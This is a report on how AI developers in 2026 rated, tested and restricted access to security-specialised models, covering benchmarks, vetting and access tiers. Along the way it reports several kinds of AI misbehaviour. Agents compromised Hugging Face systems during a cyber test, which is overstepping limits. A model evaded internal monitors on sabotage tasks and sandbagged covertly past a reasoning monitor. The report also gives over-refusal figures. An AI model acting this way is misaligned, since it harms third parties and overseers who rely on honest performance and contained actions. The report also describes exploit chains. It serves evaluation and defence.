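# Launching AI models for security work: access controls, authorisation and the risk that remains

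## What security-specialised models are and why their launches carry conditions

A security-specialised AI model is a language model that its developer has trained or adapted to find flaws in software, work out how an attacker could use them and help repair them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released such models during 2026. They first limited access to groups of approved users, a practice known as gating, and published warnings about what the models can do and what the protections around them do not cover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November 2026, is a recent example. The launches carry these conditions because defenders and attackers need the same skills and often the same code.

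### From flaw to patch

Nearly all software contains mistakes. Most do little harm, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make a program do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and that has no fix.

People find vulnerabilities by reading code and by running automated tools that feed a program huge numbers of inputs and watch for failures. Both methods miss many vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

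*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The model found a flaw, since repaired, in V8's compiler, which turns that code into machine instructions. The compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a page then used that number to pick an item from a list, the compiler might assume the number was within the list and leave out the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. V8 confines such damage to a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory, and escaping it generally takes a second vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Cyber found one of those too, and an attacker could have used the two together.

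OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and withholds the details until a fix is ready. Google fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash of each flaw that still awaited a fix. The hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. It doesn't reveal the details, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic had them on the date it published the hash.

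A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. While other machines remain unpatched, the flaw is public, and attackers can study the patch to learn where the mistake was. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), network providers can block likely routes of attack while a patch rolls out, and security teams can run an exploit against their own patched server to confirm that the patch worked.

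That last task makes the field awkward for AI developers, because writing an exploit for a known flaw is a dual-use request, one that serves a defender or an attacker equally well. OpenAI demonstrated this with a published vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites. The request was for a working exploit with documentation. On the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, either an automated filter flagged the request or the model declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks which version a site runs. When the same request came from a user whom OpenAI had vetted, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit. Milder requests can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a responsible repair or of a break-in, since the wording doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user.

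### Penetration testing and the owner's permission

Some defensive work involves carrying out an attack as well as writing an exploit. In a penetration test, a specialist tries to break into a system to learn how far an intruder could get, then reports the result to the owner. Red teaming is a broader exercise that simulates a whole attack and may also test whether the organisation's staff notice it. Shao (2026) points out in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that malicious attackers use the same methods, so restrictions on general-purpose models can block legitimate work.

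The owner's permission separates a penetration test from an intrusion. Before the test, the testers and the owner agree on an authorised scope, which sets out the systems the test may touch and the actions it may include. Without that agreement, the same actions can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States or the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain. Developers have written this rule into their terms. OpenAI, for example, prohibits "destructive or unauthorized testing", and its usage policies still apply to vetted users.

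However, a model cannot reliably verify that a user has permission to test a system. In the second half of the React demonstration, the models were asked to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user and offered to help check systems that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for specialised work, built the attack and ran it successfully against a test service. OpenAI concluded that, before widening access, it would need to be surer of each user's identity, the systems being tested and the owner's consent.

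Refusing all requests for help with security work fails the people who repair software, but granting them all helps attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, while Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the same capabilities in the wrong hands as "an equally powerful threat". Developers have commonly responded by giving some users more access than others. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and their level of access.

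### Three kinds of model

Announcements and press coverage of security models tend to use one label for three different things, which pose different risks.

One kind is a general model that happens to be good at security. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and attributed its security skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is also of this kind. OpenAI released it broadly in September 2026, although it had reached the highest cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy.

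A cyber-permissive model is one that its developer has trained to refuse fewer security requests, whether or not it is more capable. OpenAI described the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test.

The remaining kind is a model with extra training in security skills. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to get better at tasks such as finding zero-days and building exploit chains, and to refuse less. Shao reports that GPT-6 Cyber continues this combination. OpenAI also aims to keep the newer model within scope, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a model that finds and validates vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set".

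The published results for GPT-5.6-Cyber roughly separate willingness from ability. To measure willingness, OpenAI counted how often each model completed sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or raising an ordinary user's privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which GPT-5.6-Cyber is based, completed 1.5% of them. With the surrounding filters off, an option available to approved defenders, Sol completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from retraining the model, since removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests. OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with advanced scenarios, so the figures do not apply to everyday tasks such as code review, for which the company recommends the general model.

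The gain in ability was much less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, and at finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that also graded the written report, and OpenAI attributed this to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, but Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026).

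Labels do not always distinguish between training a model to be more permissive, training it for additional capabilities and loosening its filters. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber described it both as "trained to be cyber-permissive" and as fine-tuned for additional capabilities, including analysing compiled programs without their source code. Axios called GPT-5.6-Cyber a "more cyber-permissive version" of Sol, which omits its training for additional capabilities. A model's original description can also become outdated while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, and CyberMaterial reported that the new version reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for the preview. A developer can also loosen a general model's filters without retraining it. Shao writes that Google has offered vetted defenders its general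 model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

What gating can achieve depends on the kind of model. If a variant is only more permissive, the public's general model already has the same skills, so keeping the variant from attackers helps only while the general model's refusals and filters keep working. If the variant is more skilled, gating also withholds skills that the public model lacks. Gating a general model is a harder choice because it also withholds the model from people who have no interest in security. Anthropic gated Mythos Preview despite this drawback and planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model first. OpenAI released Astra widely and relied on stronger safeguards.

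### The launches of 2026

OpenAI offers its later models through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers of approved access. A user's tier determines which models they get and which requests stay blocked. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers the specialised ones. Google's counterpart is the Fairwind Program. Besides Gemini 4 Argon, Google released two smaller security models. ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered these smaller models.

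| Date in 2026 | Model | Kind | First users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | General | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Permissive, with some added skills | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | OpenAI |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Permissive | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | OpenAI |
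| July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Security variant of a general model | Government agencies and trusted partners, in a pilot | ThaiCERT |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Permissive and trained for ability | Approved users in Daybreak Red | OpenAI |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Security variant of a general model | Participants in the Fairwind Program | SiliconANGLE |
| September | Gemini 4 Argon | General | Vetted defenders | Riley |
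| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Permissive and trained for ability | A select group of approved Daybreak Red customers | Riley |

The groups that get first access vary widely in size. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the early customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber included Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare and IBM, companies that protect thousands of others. In April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its access programme, though only the highest tier would get GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that had Mythos Preview.

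### Four kinds of caveat

The warnings that accompany these launches fall into four groups, and a reader who confuses them can easily be reassured by the wrong one.

A capability caveat states how dangerous the developer judges the model to be. The developer usually bases this judgement on a capability threshold, which its safety policy defines as a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Riley notes that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top cybersecurity tier in its policy, and had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one tier lower, at "High". The rating concerns what the model could do and does not depend on its safeguards.

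An access caveat states who may use the model and on what terms. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

In a safeguard caveat, a developer acknowledges what its protections miss. These protections include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate automated filters that check requests, outputs or a model's internal activity and can block them) and monitoring what users and models do. Any of them may fail, for instance against a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, and developers do not expect to eliminate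 it. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

An evidence caveat states which conditions the tests left out and how widely their results apply. It is the easiest of the four to overlook because it tends to sit deep in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI expanded the card's account of these limitations on 9 September, six days after releasing the model.

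## Rating the capability before choosing controls

Before a developer chooses who may use a security model, it has to judge how much damage the model could do if misused. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how that company judges this and which protections it then applies. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a model below its thresholds can still help someone break into a single company.

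### The High and Critical thresholds

A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities or a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target, meaning a system whose owner has fixed the usual weaknesses and added defences. Attackers already carry out such operations but need skilled people to do so, so the main danger at this level is a greater number of attacks.

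The Critical threshold covers threats for which defenders have no precedent. A model meets it if, with tools but without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them across "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets it if, given a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets. OpenAI is concerned that a lone actor with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

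For a model rated High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because an insider or the model itself could do damage from within the laboratory. At this level, the April 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

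### From a rating to a set of controls

Each new frontier model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for closer study by experts or outside testers. The group weighs the scores with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine the rating.

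A separate report then lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. Against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses reliably, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. For a cyber-permissive model, OpenAI has to rely heavily on the last argument. The Next Web reported that OpenAI gave both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber a rating of High, although GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer sensitive requests. The rating measures ability, so tighter access has to make up for the lower refusal rate.

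OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

High and Critical are OpenAI's labels, and they do not show where Anthropic's Mythos models or Google's Gemini models would fall, though OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* treats "cyber offense" as a systemic risk and puts more weight on who gains the ability to attack. One of its criteria is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors.

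### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly. In December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It first treated a model as High in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three models in that family, including the cheapest. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Under the framework, work on safeguards begins once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

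OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and reported that the company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, though this was because its agents had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber test. Some larger training runs stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI restarted a large one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

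Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. It monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it, and required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply. Whether these measures satisfied the April 2025 rule on halting development depends on when OpenAI settled its Critical standard, a date *Path to Astra* does not give.

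### Why testers switch the safeguards off

To measure what a model can do, testers have to stop it from refusing. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the safeguards stayed on, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that it refused the task. Testers also couldn't use the score to decide how strong the safeguards need to be, because they would be assuming that the safeguards already work.

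Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On one of Astra's biology tests, OpenAI recorded a score of 63.3%, which rose to 90.0% when it counted every refusal as a correct answer. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on how refusals were counted.

OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, even when the test is run with safeguards off. Attackers may have more time, better tools or a prompting method that the testers did not try.

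### Tests that start from a known flaw

In the tests that are easiest to repeat, the model is given a vulnerability and must write a working exploit. ExploitGym contains 869 of these challenges, drawn from ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run its own code on a separate target and retrieve a secret string, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. There is no credit for partial progress. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

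ExploitBench uses 41 V8 vulnerabilities and gives credit for 16 steps on the way to a full exploit. OpenAI considers it the harder test because it leaves more defences switched on, yet Astra scored 100%. This is partly because ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts and uses vulnerabilities that experts know or strongly suspect can lead to full code execution. ExploitGym includes many that probably cannot.

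Memory probably also contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published V8 flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore warned that the score might be inflated and built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still produced full exploits far more often than Sol and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. Astra's skill clearly extended beyond recall, but the perfect score was a poor measure of that skill.

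### Searches for unknown flaws

The Critical rating depends on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI also needed tests that didn't give the model a flaw to start from. Its own security experts had Astra look for flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory. They gave it the source code, common research tools and a one-line goal, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel. The experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas, so Astra worked without the human who steers the model away from dead ends in most AI-assisted research.

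Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

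Irregular, the outside lab that also tested GPT-6 Cyber, ran a broader search. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that testers can verify, such as reading protected data, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Astra's findings included a flaw in a widely deployed database that let an attacker run commands on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that had permission to read text messages to alter or delete them.

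| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs behave without their source code; up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, nearly all zero-days, in software that resembles OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real products with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Irregular |
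| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack in many stages | 27% average | 59% average | Irregular |

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. The predictions were rough, since Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges and 30% of the Medium ones, but 39% of the Hard ones. It solved none of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

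A later round, for the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, used 288 challenges. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra 96, and again no fully hardened target was compromised. GPT-6 Cyber's lead on ExploitGym therefore did not carry over to real products. Astra's success rate fell from 38% in the earlier round to 33% in this one, which probably reflects a different mix of challenges more than any loss of skill.

These results affect how firmly the evidence supports the Critical rating. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI reports success against one browser and one operating system in its expert tests. Irregular's targets were more varied, but the best-defended ones withstood the attacks. OpenAI and Irregular may also have defined "hardened" differently. The framework leaves room for judgement here, and OpenAI chose the rating that required stronger safeguards.

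### Simulated company networks

In most serious attacks, an intruder has to break a program, move between machines, collect passwords and reach whatever is worth stealing. Testers measure a model's ability to do all this on a cyber range, a simulated network with many computers and a final objective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. However, Quinn wrote in a news report on the findings that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

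AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range AISI built to represent a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

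Two conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a real company. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and the network had no active defenders to notice the intrusion and shut it down. The missing defenders may matter more, because evading them is a separate skill. On Irregular's short tests, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, close to Sol's 51%. Zero Energy shows that the models can find their own way through a carefully built network, but not how often an alert security team would stop them.

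### Whether the claims for Mythos Preview were overstated

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on the claim that the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on several tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found strong support for the claim about exploits but much weaker support for the one about discovery.

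For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The sceptics had been misled partly because some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

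Epoch AI found that 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the effort, so much of the rise could have come from searching harder. Earlier models were also good at finding vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

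Curl is a single, unusually clean project, so it cannot show how the model does on neglected code. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That still saves defenders a lot of time, since someone has to check every reported flaw. Withholding a model denies attackers something they lack if the model is far better at writing exploits, but if it is only slightly better at finding flaws, withholding it mostly slows down the people who would fix them.

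### How a rating can go wrong

Capability tests quickly become too easy to be useful. Axios reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model hunts for a hidden string in a vulnerable system. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its version of the test as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

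A benchmark can saturate well below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored less than two points above Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated. A gap that small is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. ExploitGym's highest achievable score is also below 100%. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its original 898 vulnerabilities allow code execution. If the current version is similar, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is about three-quarters of what any model could achieve.

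Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same version of a test, run under the same limits. Neowin reported a score of 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, while OpenAI later reported 32.1% for the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer model is probably not less skilled. By September OpenAI was using an updated version of the test that blocks internet access, prevents the model from installing extra software and caps the number of tokens.

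Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out what the model can do, produces a rating that is too low. The browser attack took 41 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. This weakens any future finding that a model falls below a threshold, but not Astra's Critical rating, since sandbagging can only lower a score.

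The last mistake is to treat a score as a forecast of harm. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK government's technology department (DSIT) and cybersecurity agency (NCSC), makes this point about defensive work, warning that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities. The same caution applies to attacks. Irregular's test counted one of Astra's browser exploits as a success because the browser's sandbox was switched off. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

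People can also underrate a model by taking a launch without visible damage as proof that the model is harmless, when limited access, working safeguards or fast patching may have prevented the damage. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

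## Choosing who gets access

A developer that restricts access to a model has to choose who may use it. Anthropic began by inviting organisations it had picked itself. OpenAI let people apply and tried to automate the checks. By the autumn of 2026, each company had adopted part of the other's approach.

### Invitation or application

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in widely used software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the original group at roughly 50 organisations and announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would cause a catastrophe. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare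 organisations, as well as vendors whose code many others rely on.

A developer that gives access to only a few partners can get to know each one, and one vendor's repairs can protect millions of people who never use the model. Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. But it did not expect a short list to be enough for long, because "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced security tools.

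OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, it argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and planned to automate the checks over time. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), individuals could join by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the verification company Persona processed. Ordinary models then refused fewer of their requests, but they did not get access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI kept for the highest tier.

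OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now operates as Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reported that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, but OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of them at launch. Anthropic widened access in October, when it let organisations and individuals apply for newer Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid Claude plan can now apply but, if approved, would have more requests blocked than a professional testing team.

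### Vetting step by step

**Application.** Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts one application per organisation, which an account owner or administrator must submit. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (who earn rewards for reporting flaws) apply for themselves. OpenAI has separate routes for individuals, enterprises and governments. Google DeepMind directs applicants to their Google Cloud account team, so in practice an organisation needs to be a Google Cloud customer.

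To verify identity, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and secure their account with a hardware key before the identity check begins. These checks tie an account to a real person and make it harder for someone who loses access to return under another name, but they reveal little about what that person intends to do.

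**Checks on the organisation.** Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an enterprise fills in a form and then completes a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, which verifies the company's details. After that, OpenAI reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Google looks into an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations.

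Anthropic asks for more evidence from teams that want to carry out test attacks. A company's own red team must show that the company has an established security programme, for instance through a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its skill. An outside testing firm can instead offer one recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of flaws for reporting one. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

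**Stated use.** Applicants describe their security work and how the model would help. Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems, because vetting a security firm does not vet its customers. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each service or product that a firm offers to clients. The firm's staff may use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model.

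Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand has lengthened the wait for the middle tier. It sets no target for the highest tier. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier can use it while the review continues. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

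An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also explained that the company might refuse an organisation whose main business falls outside defence, or one that a government could compel to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. OpenAI has given access to some organisations of this kind, according to TechRadar, which lists defence organisations and law enforcement agencies among Daybreak's users.

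Once an organisation is approved, its administrators choose which employees get access. In Anthropic's upper two tiers, they may add only members of the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. Anthropic therefore depends partly on employers to vet the people who will use the model.

**Renewal and removal.** Approved users have to meet new conditions as developers introduce them. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to adopt stronger account security or lose access. Anthropic will tighten the rules for its lowest tier on 15 December. Developers can also withdraw a model from users in good standing. OpenAI, for example, will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving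 customers without approval is one ground for removal. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

### How many hostile applicants get through

Even strict vetting will probably admit someone hostile if enough people apply. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them are hostile, and each hostile applicant has a 95% chance of being rejected. On average, 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 hostile applicants get in. The chance that vetting stops all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets in is about 92%.

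| Share of hostile applicants rejected | Average number admitted | Chance that at least one gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

The calculation assumes that each decision is independent. If several attackers use the same convincing forgery, they may all get in or all fail. The average number admitted would still be 2.5, but the chance of admitting at least one would be lower and the chance of admitting many would be higher. If every rejected attacker could apply once more with a fresh 5% chance, the average would rise to about 4.9 and the chance of admitting at least one to over 99%. A reviewer who remembers the first application should admit fewer.

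Strict checks also keep out some defenders. If the same checks wrongly rejected 5% of the 9,950 honest applicants, the developer would turn away about 500 defenders to keep out 47 or 48 attackers.

A hand-picked list gives the developer fewer chances to admit an attacker by mistake. With the same proportion of attackers, a list of 200 candidates would include one, who would have a 5% chance of being admitted. The proportion should be lower when the developer issues the invitations. Vetting cannot prevent later misuse by someone who was honest when they applied, and a large programme will probably admit at least one attacker despite it. The damage an admitted attacker can do depends on what their access tier allows.

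### What each tier opens

Daybreak Blue covers tasks such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals, enterprises and governments can apply for Blue. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but it now offers Red only to enterprises, apart from a few individual exceptions.

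| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
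| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved customers only |
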